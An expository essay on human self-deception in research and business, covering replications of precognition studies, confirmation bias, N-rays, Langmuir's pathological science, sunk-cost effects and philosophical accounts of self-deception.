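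Ten laboratories in nine countries tested 2,115 people, who made 37,836 guesses with erotic pictures and got 49.89 per cent right. Bem's 53.1 per cent had come from 1,560 guesses. If the true rate had been 51 per cent, the project would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of detecting it, though it could easily have missed a rate of 50.2 per cent. Kekecs and colleagues also found no sign that a gifted minority did well while others did badly, or that participants did better with experimenters who believed in the paranormal. They concluded that Bem's original finding was probably an artefact, but did not claim to have disproved precognition in general.

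### A reverse effect that came and went

A still larger project used almost the same procedure online. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, ran three studies with 26,483 people. Study 1 collected its own data but followed the Transparent Psi Project's plan, including the preset total of 37,836 guesses. A recruitment company found its participants, who took part on their own computers.

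These participants were right 49.48 per cent of the time, so Study 1 failed to replicate Bem's result. Walleczek and colleagues then noticed the figure was rather low and ran an unplanned test for a difference from 50 per cent in either direction. It gave p = 0.042, as though people were using precognition to avoid the erotic pictures. But this was one of six such comparisons, and Bem's fifth experiment had six kinds of picture, so a lucky success was as likely here as it was there. Another group in the same study saw erotic pictures in half as many trials and scored 50.10 per cent.

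They decided to test the reverse effect again before publishing it. They preregistered Study 2 with 127,000 guesses, and it confirmed the effect, with 49.65 per cent correct (p = 0.013). This result is about 11 times as probable if the true rate is 49.48 per cent as it is if the true rate is 50 per cent. When a second random number generator made the guesses instead of people, the results stayed close to 50 per cent, so there was no obvious fault in the software.

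Many researchers would have stopped after a surprising finding and a successful preregistered replication, but Walleczek and colleagues ran Study 3 with 217,800 guesses. This gave them a better than 95 per cent chance of detecting a true success rate of 49.61 per cent, the average of the first two studies. People were right 50.07 per cent of the time (p = 0.496). That result is about 8,000 times as probable under pure guessing as under a true rate of 49.61 per cent, which far outweighs the evidence from Study 2. Across all the guesses with erotic pictures in the three studies, the success rate is 49.9 per cent (p ≈ 0.16).

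Walleczek and colleagues think a false positive is the more plausible explanation for Study 2, although they haven't identified its cause. Some parapsychologists instead attribute failed replications to "experimenter psi", the idea that the experimenter's own psychic powers interfere. Walleczek and colleagues know of no reliable evidence for it.

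## How believers choose tests, read results and excuse failures

When a test goes badly, a believer can nearly always blame something other than the idea. Blaming a failed replication on the experimenter's psychic powers is an unusual example of this ordinary habit. Confirmation bias can also affect what people choose to test and how they read the result. Psychologists have studied all of these steps, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

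### Testing where success seems likely

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason gave students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them the numbers fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he would say whether each set fitted. Most students guessed something like "numbers that go up by two" and tried sets such as 6, 8, 10. He said yes every time, and they became confident. But the rule was any three increasing numbers, and only 6 of the 29 students got it right with their first announced answer. A student who believed the rule was "up by two" could discover her mistake only by trying a set she expected to fail, such as 2, 4, 7.

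*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) disputes many psychologists' conclusion that people avoid evidence against their ideas. It defines a positive test as trying a case where one expects success, and a negative test as trying a case where one expects failure. Positive tests misled Wason's students because every set that fitted their rule also fitted the true rule, which was broader.

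Klayman and Ha give the example of a manufacturer who thinks television commercials are the way to sell his products. If any visual advertising would work, he can run commercials forever without learning that magazine ads would have worked just as well. But if only prime-time commercials work, his idea is too broad, and he will find out as soon as a daytime commercial fails. Experiments with magazines would not have shown this.

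Positive tests are usually the better choice when successes are rare. Suppose that 5 of 100 ways to advertise work, and that the manufacturer has picked out five, of which three really do work. If he tries one of his five, he has a 2 in 5 chance of exposing a mistake. If he tries one of the other 95, his chance is 2 in 95, or about 2 per cent. More generally, if a proportion t of all cases succeed and his idea picks out the same proportion, then

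chance that a positive test exposes an error = (1 − t)/t × chance that a negative test does.

When t is 5 per cent, the positive test is 19 times as likely as the negative test to expose an error. It is more likely to do so whenever t is below one half.

The capsule researcher tested her capsule only under conditions where she hoped it would work. This served her well, because 19 of her 20 trials failed and gave her evidence against it. Her mistake was how she treated those failures afterward.

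The founder is in more danger from positive tests. Suppose he had launched a new sales page in December, when people buy more courses from any page. Each week it would sell more than the old page did in autumn, and he would credit the new headline. To find his mistake, he would have to show some December visitors the old page, which he expects to do badly.

Ryan Tweney and colleagues made Wason's task much easier in 1980 by changing the labels. Instead of answering yes or no, they told people that each set of numbers was either "DAX" or "MED". Increasing numbers were DAX and everything else was MED. Klayman and Ha report that people then ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover. Looking for examples of MED led them to try sets they would otherwise have neglected. People seem to find it easier to test a rival idea than to try to disprove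 their own.

### Stricter standards for unwelcome results

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, studied how people judge evidence they are given. They questioned 151 undergraduates about capital punishment and chose 24 supporters who thought it deterred murder and 24 opponents who doubted this. Each of these 48 students read about two studies, one comparing murder rates in states with and without the death penalty and the other comparing rates before and after states adopted it.

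The experimenters had invented both studies, so they could swap the conclusions. Half the students read that the first study supported deterrence and the second undermined it, and the other half read the reverse. In both groups, students thought the study that agreed with them was better research. One supporter complained that an unwelcome study hadn't covered enough time, while an opponent saw no strong evidence against the same study. Because the methods were identical, only the conclusions could explain the difference.

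The students also said reading this mixed evidence had made their views more extreme. This became the experiment's best-known result, but it has held up less well. In 1991 Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear technology the same information about nuclear accidents and near misses. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) reports that 54 per cent of the supporters said they had become more favourable and 7 per cent less. Among opponents, 45 per cent became more hostile and 7 per cent less.

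These people were reporting their own change of mind, and someone who says a text has strengthened her view may hold the same view as before. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues, and polarisation in the attitude changes they reported on capital punishment. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a 1996 study, concluded that real polarisation happens but is infrequent. Some of what looks like polarisation comes from people who had no opinion and formed a moderate one. Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments and found no evidence that contrary information pushes people further away from it.

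There is stronger evidence that people are biased in how they judge studies. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments in which people judged information that was as similar as possible except for the side it favoured. It found a moderate bias, about equal in liberals and conservatives. A person can rate an unwelcome study lower because of its conclusion and still move a little towards that conclusion.

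Peter Ditto and David Lopez had already studied how people apply the stricter standard in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). They asked students to test their own saliva for an enzyme with a strip of paper that never changed colour. Some students believed an unchanged strip meant they lacked the enzyme and were at risk of illness, and others believed it meant they were fine. Students in the first group waited longer before accepting that the test was finished, and more of them tested themselves again. In another experiment, students with the bad result thought the test was less accurate and gave more reasons it might have gone wrong.

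Checking bad medical news makes sense because a false alarm is easy to correct and a real illness is serious. In research, the same habit distorts the results. If the capsule researcher repeats her failed tests but accepts her successful ones, she can discover that a failure was false but not that a success was.

Trained reviewers also apply a double standard. For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers versions of one manuscript with the same methods but different results. Reviewers rated the methods an average of 4.2 on a six-point scale when the results supported the popular view in their field, and 2.4 when the results contradicted it. Mahoney had also accidentally left a mistake in the manuscript. About 70 per cent of the reviewers who saw contradictory results noticed it, compared with 25 per cent of those who saw supportive ones. These groups were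 small because he had divided the reviewers among five versions.

Emerson and colleagues ran a larger test in 2010 with more than 200 reviewers for orthopaedic journals. When a fabricated paper reported that a treatment made a difference, 97 per cent recommended publication, compared with 80 per cent when it reported no difference. The reviewers also found about half as many of the planted errors in the positive version. They may have preferred positive findings whether or not they believed in the treatment.

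People are sometimes right to judge a study by its result. If there is already good evidence that a treatment works, a study that finds no effect is more likely than others to contain a mistake. Lord and colleagues accept this, but they think it is an error to use a belief to decide which studies are sound and then count those studies as further support for the same belief.

Rabin and Schrag quote an example from the philosopher Karl Popper. In 1919, Popper described a child's case to the psychiatrist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that he supposed it was now thousand-and-one-fold. He suspected that Adler had interpreted each of the earlier cases by the theory too, and then counted it as new evidence for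 the theory.

### Which assumption failed?

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that nobody can test a scientific hypothesis on its own. A prediction also depends on background assumptions, called auxiliary assumptions, such as that the equipment works. The capsule researcher predicts that the capsule group will recall more words. Her prediction depends on the capsule improving memory, but also on the capsules containing enough of the herb, the volunteers swallowing them, the word list being neither too easy nor too hard, and the two groups starting with equally good memories.

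If H is her hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ are the auxiliary assumptions and O is the result she predicts, then the prediction has the form

if H and A₁ and ... and Aₙ, then O.

When O doesn't happen, she can deduce only that at least one of H, A₁, ..., Aₙ is false. She can logically blame the dose, and such excuses are sometimes correct.

Successes depend on background assumptions too. The capsule group could do better because its members had better memories, or because the person marking the tests knew who had taken the capsule. So a fair researcher would look for faults as hard after a success as after a failure.

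Working scientists seldom seem to blame their theory when an experiment gives unexpected results. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent long periods in molecular biology laboratories, recording meetings and reading notebooks. According to a magazine profile quoted in *learning from science*, more than half of the data he saw scientists collect were unexpected, and in some laboratories more than three-quarters. In 2004 Dunbar and three colleagues reported on 165 experiments in three leading laboratories. When results didn't match expectations, the scientists blamed the way they had run the experiment, rather than their theory, in 88 per cent of cases, according to *Worries grow about repeatability of scientific studies* (2015), a blog post that draws on an article by the journalist Regina Nuzzo.

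That figure doesn't prove bias. Experiments in molecular biology often go wrong for mundane reasons, and 88 per cent might be about right. But the scientists did little to check results that matched their expectations, although faulty experiments can produce those too. Dunbar also found that they began to revise their theories when the same unexpected result kept recurring. The capsule researcher changed the conditions after every failure, so she could treat each failure as a new surprise with a new cause.

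In particle physics, this uneven checking once produced a false discovery. In 1967 a group at CERN, the European laboratory in Geneva, was studying a short-lived particle called the A2, which appears as a bump in a graph of energies. In the middle of the bump they found a dip, which contradicted all experience, and the probability that it was a chance fluctuation seemed to be less than 0.1 per cent. Cromer (1993), in *Pathological Science*, describes how physicists from Northeastern University in Boston looked for the dip and didn't find it. They first suspected their own equipment, but in 1971 they announced that they had found no dip, and other groups soon confirmed their result.

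A CERN physicist explained that his group had divided its data into batches. Whenever a batch had no dip, they searched it for something wrong "and we always found something". They searched the batches with a dip less carefully. Every run of such a complicated experiment has some fault, so they could always find a reason to throw out an unwelcome batch. (Cromer taught at Northeastern, and the remark reached him through a colleague on the rival team, so this is one side's account.)

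Suppose that there is no dip, that half the batches lean towards one by chance, and that the physicists find a genuine fault in each of the others and discard it. The batches they keep will lean towards a dip by 0.8 standard deviations on average. With 20 of them, the combined z is 0.8 × √20 = 3.6, which gives a p-value of about 0.0002.

### How a false belief survives more evidence

The economists Rabin and Schrag built a model in which even a large amount of evidence may not correct a biased reader. A person considers two hypotheses that seem equally likely at first, for instance that the capsule works and that it doesn't. She then receives a series of independent signals, each of which points to the truth with probability θ (theta), which is more than one half. Each signal multiplies the odds of the hypothesis it supports by θ/(1 − θ), which is 1.5 if θ is 0.6.

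Once she leans towards one hypothesis, she misreads each contrary signal as a favourable one with probability q. She never misreads favourable signals, and she doesn't know that she misreads contrary ones.

Suppose the capsule is useless but she has come to think that it works. The next signal can look favourable in two ways. It may really point the wrong way, with probability 1 − θ, or it may point the right way and she misreads it, with probability qθ. Altogether,

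chance that the next signal looks favourable = (1 − θ) + qθ.

If this is less than one half, she will see more contrary signals than favourable ones, and they will sooner or later bring her back to even odds. However often she adopts the false belief, she will lose it again, and eventually she will settle on the truth. If it is more than one half, her confidence tends to grow, and she may never come back. A false belief can therefore become permanent when

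(1 − θ) + qθ > 1/2
qθ > θ − 1/2
q > 1 − 1/(2θ).

If her signals are right 60 per cent of the time (θ = 0.6), the threshold is 1 − 1/1.2, or one in six, so misreading slightly more than one in six contrary signals is enough to trap her. If they are right 90 per cent of the time (θ = 0.9), she would have to misread more than 44 per cent of contrary signals.

We can calculate how often she ends up trapped when θ = 0.6 and q = 1/2. While she believes the falsehood, a signal looks favourable with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Let r be the chance that she ever loses a lead of one signal. Either the next signal cancels the lead, or it extends the lead to two and she must lose both, so r = 0.3 + 0.7r². This gives r = 0.3/0.7, or about 43 per cent. While she believes the truth, a signal looks favourable with probability 0.8, and the same reasoning gives 0.2/0.8, or 25 per cent.

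Her first signal is wrong 40 per cent of the time, and in 57 per cent of those cases she never returns to even odds, which makes 23 per cent. It is right 60 per cent of the time, and in 75 per cent of those cases she never returns, which makes 45 per cent. Otherwise she gets back to even odds and the process starts again. In the long run she becomes certain of the falsehood with a probability of 23/(23 + 45), or 34 per cent. Rabin and Schrag give these figures for θ = 0.6:

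| Share of contrary signals misread (q) | Chance of ending up certain of the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 1/6 or less | 0% |
| 1/4 | 18% |
| 1/3 | 26% |
| 1/2 | 34% |
| 3/4 | 38% |

Researchers and founders usually favour their ideas from the start, which can make them more likely to end up certain of a false one. In a model where each piece of evidence points to the truth 60 per cent of the time, suppose a researcher misreads half of the evidence against whichever hypothesis she currently favours as support for it. If she starts with no preference, she has a 34 per cent chance of ending up certain of the false hypothesis. If she starts by giving it a probability of 60 per cent, as she would after seeing a single piece of evidence for it, that chance rises to 72 per cent.

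Someone who excuses a failure ignores it, which is a milder error than misreading it as a success. Rabin and Schrag expect a model with ignored signals to behave in much the same way, though by the same algebra the threshold doubles to 2 − 1/θ. A useless capsule succeeds in one trial in 20 on average. The capsule researcher excused all 19 of her failures, and if successes and failures carried equal weight, she would have had to ignore more than 18 of them to keep gaining confidence.

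The model assumes that every signal is equally strong and that q never changes. Rabin and Schrag show that evidence can fail to correct a biased person, but not how often this happens, because they don't estimate q for real people. They also find that someone who has recently changed her mind probably has too little confidence in her new view, because she had been misreading the evidence for it until then.

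### N-rays

In this model a person receives signals correctly but misreads them. Expectation can also shape what people see. In 1903 René Blondlot, a distinguished physicist in Nancy, France, announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. He believed that hot wires, sunlit bricks and people gave them off. The rays were invisible but supposedly made a dim object slightly brighter, so observers sat in a dark room and watched a faint spark or a patch of glowing paint. Within a year at least 30 papers supporting the discovery had appeared, though many skilled physicists elsewhere saw nothing.

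The American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory in 1904 and described the visit in a letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprints in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*. His hosts showed him a spark that brightened when N-rays reached it. Wood saw no change, and they told him that his eyes weren't sensitive enough. He then asked them to watch the screen and say when he put his hand in the path of the rays. They never got it right, and they reported changes while his hand was still.

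Next, they used an aluminium prism to spread the rays into a spectrum. They located its bright lines to within a tenth of a millimetre, though the beam was about 3 millimetres wide. Wood removed the prism in the dark, and they went on finding the lines in the same places. When he asked them to tell from the screen which way round he had placed the prism, they were wrong all three times and blamed fatigue. One of them could see a dim clock face better when Wood held a steel file near his eyes, and saw it just as well when Wood secretly swapped the file for a piece of wood.

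Blondlot's laboratory had been running positive tests. The observers knew when the rays were supposed to be present, looked for a brighter screen and saw one. They believed that N-rays brightened the screen, but it seemed brighter whenever they expected it to. Like Wason's students, they could discover this only by trying a case that should fail, and they had to do so without telling the observer. Wood ran such a test when he removed the prism.

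*Pathological Science* (1968), the transcript of a 1953 talk by the chemist Irving Langmuir, describes how German physicists found a likely reason for the illusion. N-ray observers would check that a faintly lit sheet of paper was visible by moving a hand in front of it and looking for the hand. The Germans found that people who didn't know where the paper was could "see" their hand just as well when it was behind the paper. They knew where their hand was, and in very dim light this convinced them that they saw it.

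An early guess can also impair later perception. Rabin and Schrag describe an experiment in which Bruner and Potter showed about 90 people blurred pictures and slowly brought them into focus. Everyone finished with the same image, but over half of those who started with a slight blur recognised the pictures, compared with less than a quarter of those who started with a severe blur. The second group had formed guesses from poor evidence and had trouble giving them up.

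After Wood's letter, the French Academy of Sciences received only one more report confirming N-rays. Blondlot kept working on them after he retired in 1909.

### Langmuir's signs, and an objection

Langmuir used the name "pathological science" for cases in which honest researchers fool themselves about effects that don't exist. He saw one such case in 1929, when he visited Bergen Davis and his colleague Barnes at Columbia University. They were counting faint flashes on a screen, and believed the count changed sharply when they set a voltage to within a hundredth of a volt of the right value. Langmuir quietly asked their assistant to set wrong values while pretending to adjust the meter as usual. Barnes's counts then had nothing to do with the voltage.

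When Langmuir told Barnes that he had never measured anything, Barnes immediately replied that there was gas in the tube and that a temperature change must have bent the metal plates. Davis presented the results to the National Academy of Sciences anyway. But in 1931 he and Barnes reported that they couldn't reproduce the effect and that suggestion might have influenced the counts.

From this and similar cases Langmuir drew up six signs:

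- A barely detectable cause produces the largest effect, and a stronger cause doesn't increase it. Ten bricks gave no more N-rays than one.
- The effect stays close to the limit of what anyone can detect, or takes a great many measurements to show.
- The researchers claim great accuracy.
- They propose fantastic theories that contradict experience.
- They answer criticism with excuses invented on the spot.
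- The share of supporters rises to about half and then gradually falls to nothing.

Cromer retells an example of the fifth sign from Langmuir's 1934 visit to the parapsychologist J. B. Rhine. Rhine asked people to guess which of five symbols was on each of 25 cards, so chance alone gives an average of 5 right. He had published an average of 7, but had left out low scores that would have brought it down to 5. He thought some people had scored low on purpose to spite him, and that it would be dishonest to include their scores. He even took the low scores as further evidence for extrasensory perception, so pure guessing, which produces both high and low scores, would have given him plenty of support.

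The list describes past failures, and some of it doesn't help much in judging a new claim. Nobody can use the sixth sign until the argument is over. Many real effects are also small and need a lot of measurements, and relativity and quantum theory also contradicted everyday experience.

In his lecture *Pathological Disbelief*, the physicist and Nobel laureate Josephson (2004) describes scientists who reject real phenomena for reasons as bad as those Langmuir's subjects had for believing in unreal ones. His example is continental drift, which most scientists dismissed despite good evidence when Alfred Wegener proposed it. In Josephson's view, critics now go through Langmuir's list instead of examining the data. He also points out that when some groups find an effect and others don't, the successful groups may be better at creating the right conditions.

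Duhem's argument supports him on this last point, and it can be hard to tell at the time whether blaming the conditions is justified. But a spokesman for the CERN group defended the dip in much the same way, saying that they saw it because their experiment had better resolution. Scientists can make this reply whether they are right or wrong, so it isn't evidence for either side. Better tests can show which they are. When Wood secretly removed the prism that was supposed to produce the N-ray spectrum, Blondlot's observers kept finding the spectrum, which showed that they were imagining it. The evidence for continental drift, by contrast, became much stronger when geologists surveyed the sea floor.

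Josephson and Cromer disagree about cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a small electrolytic cell, and offered the heat it gave off as proof. Cromer considers this a textbook case of pathological science. If fusion had produced that much heat, he writes, it would also have released enough neutrons to kill them both, and they concluded from the missing neutrons that they had discovered a new kind of nuclear reaction. Josephson thought the effect was probably real and that journals were suppressing the evidence. He predicted that a review then under way at the US Department of Energy would almost inevitably find in favour of fusion if the reviewers looked at the research. After they examined it, the department reported in December 2004 much the same conclusions as in 1989. The reviewers were split on whether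 the cells produced extra heat, and most were not convinced that nuclear reactions were taking place.

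## Sunk costs, optimism and self-deception

Someone who blames a failed trial on the conditions still has to decide whether to run another. After sixteen failures, the capsule researcher has used 1,600 volunteers and most of two years, and she can't get any of it back. Economists call this a sunk cost and advise ignoring it, because it is the same whether she stops or goes on. They recommend comparing only what the next trial will cost with what it is likely to bring. Many people find this hard, and people who have already paid for a project also tend to rate its chances of success more highly.

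Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline company and deciding whether to fund a plane invisible to radar, when a rival had just begun selling a faster and more economical one. Of the 48 students told that the company had already spent $10 million and finished 90 per cent of the work, 41 chose to pay for the rest. Another 60 were told that the company had spent nothing and that an employee was proposing to build such a plane for $1 million. Only 10 of them agreed.

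Arkes and Blumer then asked new students how likely the plane was to succeed financially. The average answer was 41 per cent when the company had already spent the money and 34 per cent when it had not. The researchers couldn't tell whether people continued because they were optimistic or became optimistic because they had decided to continue.

They also ran a test with real money. They randomly charged 60 people buying season tickets at a university theatre $15, $13 or $8, and left out six who had come as couples. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.1 tickets, while each discount group averaged 3.3. Over the last five plays there was no significant difference.

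This famous result is weaker than it looks. Price made no significant difference over the season as a whole, and the comparisons for the first half are significant only because Arkes and Blumer tested for a difference in one direction. They say they split the season because the effect might change over time, but we can't know what they would have concluded if the effect had appeared only in the second half.

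### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a course of action after it has gone badly. In a 1976 study, Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive funding a company's two divisions. Half chose which division would get an initial $10 million, and the other half were told that a predecessor had chosen. The students then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division did either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million on average. In the other three groups, the division chosen first got an average of between $8 million and $9.5 million. Staw concluded that people invest more in a failing choice to justify having made it.

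Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers repeated the experiment with 365 Polish speakers and reported the results in Economics and Business Review (2021). It made no difference who had made the first decision, and people gave somewhat more to whichever division was doing well. But Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to explain it briefly in writing, and Białek and colleagues left this step out because they thought it might affect memory. If people escalate to justify themselves, writing a justification could matter a good deal. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found "partial support" for Staw. Besides the Polish study, FORRT's database entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists one replication, which had mixed results.

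The wider literature supports the sunk-cost effect more strongly. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 100 results and found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations, and 0.44 for decisions about continuing a project. They calculated that adding 148 unpublished studies with no effect would lower the overall average to 0.2. Training in economics did not significantly reduce the effect.

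But the effect varies widely. For decisions about continuing a project, Roth and colleagues estimate that true effects differ between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.8, even after adjusting for factors such as participants' age and background. If the effects follow a normal curve, past spending would make people less willing to continue in more than a quarter of situations.

Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found that when people played for real money, those who had made a larger first investment were less likely to make a second. This is the reverse of the usual sunk cost effect, which did appear in imaginary scenarios.

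Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, sold 1,806 people a ticket to a paid counting task. Buyers knew the price would be $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50, but learned which only after buying. This avoids a problem they see in the theatre study, where a higher price could have suggested better plays. People who paid $2 more worked 1.1 minutes longer on average on a task that took about 14 minutes, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations (one-sided p = 0.054). The researchers also varied how long people had to watch an advert before a YouTube video. A longer wait did not make people watch more of the video overall, and more of them left before it began.

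Roth and colleagues found larger effects on continuing a project in surveys and field studies, so sunk costs seem to matter outside imaginary scenarios too. Past spending probably keeps some people going, but the size of the effect depends on the situation and may be very small.

People may also persist for reasons other than justifying an earlier choice. Arkes and Blumer thought that people hate to appear wasteful. They asked students which of two identical dinners they would eat, one bought for $3 and one for $5, if they had cooked both and could eat only one. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 one. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* replicated two of three later studies by Arkes on the same idea.

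The wish to avoid waste can't be the whole explanation, though. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports that people persisted more after making an effort even when stopping wasted nothing. They also persisted more after a partner's effort, and when they thought the partner could see their decision. The researchers had not predicted this last effect, so it needs a new test. If it holds, it may apply to founders with employees and investors, who are nearly always being watched.

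### When little work remains

Continuing a project can be sensible even when it will lose money overall. Suppose a founder has spent £9,000 on recording an online course, needs another £1,000 to finish it, and expects it to bring in £3,000. He should finish it, although he would have been foolish to start if he had known the total cost. If finishing would cost £5,000, he should stop. The £9,000 is gone in both cases, so he should compare only the remaining cost with the expected income.

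In the story about the plane, the company that had spent more also had less work left. Some students may have continued because a plane that is 90 per cent finished seems less risky than one that has only been proposed, which would also help explain their higher estimate of success. In 1993 Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied spending and completion separately. How near a project was to completion strongly affected people's willingness to continue, while the amount already spent had little effect. Roth and colleagues' figures suggest the opposite, if anything, since studies that failed to control for such confounds tended to find smaller sunk-cost effects. It is still unclear how much of the published effect is reasonable.

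The capsule researcher can't use this defence, because her sixteen failures have not reduced the work that remains. Her seventeenth trial will need 100 volunteers, just as the first did. The failures have also barely raised the chance that the capsule works in the seventeenth variant, though she may feel that she must be getting close after ruling out so many conditions. On the earlier assumptions (a 10 per cent chance that the capsule works in exactly one of 20 variants, and trials with 80 per cent power), that chance was 0.50 per cent before she began and is 0.53 per cent after sixteen failures. The chance that the capsule works in any variant has fallen from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent, and a useless seventeenth variant still has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding by luck.

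### Building a case for the conclusion one wants

Wanting the capsule to work may explain why she runs another trial, but not how she comes to believe in it, because people can't simply decide to believe something pleasant. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case that would convince an impartial observer, and accept the conclusion only if they can. Their wishes affect which memories they search for and which rules of reasoning they apply. Because they feel they are weighing evidence, they keep what Kunda calls an "illusion of objectivity".

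In one set of experiments, Kunda and her colleagues Rasyid Sanitioso and Geoffrey Fong told some students that outgoing people do better academically and others that reserved people do. The students then found it easier to remember times when they had behaved in the favoured way. But their memories limited how far they could change their view of themselves, and outgoing students did not start to think of themselves as shy.

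The main objection to Kunda's account is that this can be explained without wishful thinking. A student who gets good marks and learns that outgoing people get good marks has some reason to think she is more outgoing than she had supposed. More generally, people who start with different beliefs will draw different conclusions from the same evidence, even if they don't care about the answer. This explanation is hard to rule out because telling people something that changes what they want to be true often gives them new information too.

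If Kunda is right, somebody with 20 varied trials has much more to build a case from than somebody with a single failed one. A useless capsule will beat the dummy pill by at least a little in about ten of the 20, and in about four the p-value for a gain will be below 0.20, which an enthusiast can call promising. The variations also provide excuses. Suppose she tests all eight combinations of dose (single or double), time of day (morning or evening) and volunteers' age (under or over sixty). Whichever one succeeds, each of the other seven differs from it in at least one way, so she has a possible explanation for every failure.

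She can also switch between two reasonable rules. When a trial fails, she can say that one small trial proves little, which is true. When a trial succeeds, she can say that a result this large would be unusual if the capsule did nothing, which is also true of a single trial. Her mistake is using the first rule only for failures and the second only for successes.

If she had run the same trial 20 times and succeeded once, the success would have looked like luck, even to an enthusiast. Because she changed something each time, she could treat each trial as the only test of a different claim, and believe that the successful claim had never failed.

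### Can people deceive themselves on purpose?

When one person deceives another, the deceiver knows the truth and intends the victim to believe something false. Some philosophers think self-deception works the same way, with one person in both roles. This view raises two puzzles. The researcher would have to believe that the capsule works while also believing that it is useless, since otherwise she would have nothing to hide. She would also have to carry out a plan to deceive herself, which should fail as soon as she notices it.

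Donald Davidson answered that a mind can be partly divided, so someone can hold two contradictory beliefs without ever putting them together. Other philosophers argue that self-deception can happen over time. Suppose the researcher knows that her failed trials were real tests, but labels the folder "pilot work" because she expects to forget this. Two years later she finds the folder and believes the label. She has deceived herself on purpose without ever holding both beliefs at once.

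Davidson's answer makes one part of the mind look like a second person who makes plans and keeps secrets, which is nearly as puzzling as the original problem. The folder example avoids this difficulty, but few people who fool themselves seem to act so deliberately.

Alfred Mele thinks both puzzles come from taking the comparison with lying too literally. His conditions, described earlier, require only that the researcher's wishes bias how she treats the evidence. She doesn't need to plan to deceive herself or secretly know the truth.

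José Luis Bermúdez objects that this doesn't explain why people deceive themselves about some things and not others. Plenty of researchers badly want an idea to work and have ambiguous results, yet admit it has failed. If wishes biased people automatically, these researchers should have deceived themselves too. Someone who believes in intentional self-deception can answer that these researchers never formed the intention to deceive themselves.

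Mele's answer draws on psychologists who think people test beliefs with an eye to which mistake would hurt more. Let p be the probability that the capsule works, r the cost to her of wrongly rejecting it, and a the cost of wrongly accepting it. Accepting it then has the lower expected cost when

p × r > (1 − p) × a, or p > a/(a + r).

If giving up a working capsule would feel nine times as bad as persisting with a useless one, the threshold is 1/10, which the 10 per cent chance she gave the capsule at the start already equals. A colleague with less to lose would want far more evidence. The rule is reasonable for deciding whether to run another trial. It becomes self-deception when she treats a claim that was only worth testing as one she has good reason to believe. Mele can therefore explain why two people with the same wish react differently, but only if we can measure how bad each mistake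 would feel to them without first looking at what they ended up believing.

### The cold-water experiment

In 1984, George Quattrone and Amos Tversky tried to produce self-deception in a laboratory. They asked 38 students to keep an arm in painfully cold water for as long as they could bear. The students then exercised and were told that there were two types of heart, one of which was linked to a longer and healthier life. Half were told that people with the good type can stand cold water for longer after exercise, and the other half were told the reverse. All the students then put an arm back in the water.

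Holding out longer can't make anyone's heart healthier, but 27 of the 38 participants changed their times in the direction that indicated a healthy heart. Only nine admitted trying to. About 60 per cent of those who denied it concluded that they had the healthy type of heart, compared with two of the nine who admitted it.

Quattrone and Tversky's students seem to have acted for a reason that most of them didn't acknowledge, which fits the view that people deceive themselves intentionally. But the results also fit Mele's view. A student who hopes for a healthy heart may find the cold a little easier to bear without planning to cheat, and the experiment doesn't show that students who believed the good news also believed the opposite. Some may have been embarrassed to admit that they had tried to change their results. Others may have felt the cold differently because the experimenter had told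 them what to expect.

Steven Sloman, Philip Fernbach and York Hagmayer ran four related experiments for *Self-deception requires vagueness* (2010). The task was to follow dots on a screen as quickly as possible, and participants heard beforehand that speed was a sign of either high or low intelligence. They adjusted their speed to get the flattering result when the feedback was in vague words, but not when it was in exact figures. This supports Kunda's claim that people need to be able to build a case for what they want to believe. It also suggests that the capsule researcher would find it harder to fool herself if she kept a list of all 20 trials and their p-values on the wall.

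### Believing in order to persuade

Kunda and Mele explain how people come to hold false beliefs that they like. In *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011), William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because it made them better at deceiving others. A liar has to remember two stories, hide one of them and control his nerves, and any of this may give him away. Someone who believes his own story has nothing to hide, and others are also likely to forgive him more easily if they find out that it was false.

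The main objection is that liars seldom need to deceive themselves in order to deceive others. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which people tried to tell lies from true statements, and found that they were right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If listeners are that bad at spotting lies, a liar gains little by believing his own story, and acting on a false belief can do him great harm. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that most such studies involve strangers who have little at stake and can't ask questions. An investor who questions a founder for an afternoon has a better chance of catching a lie.

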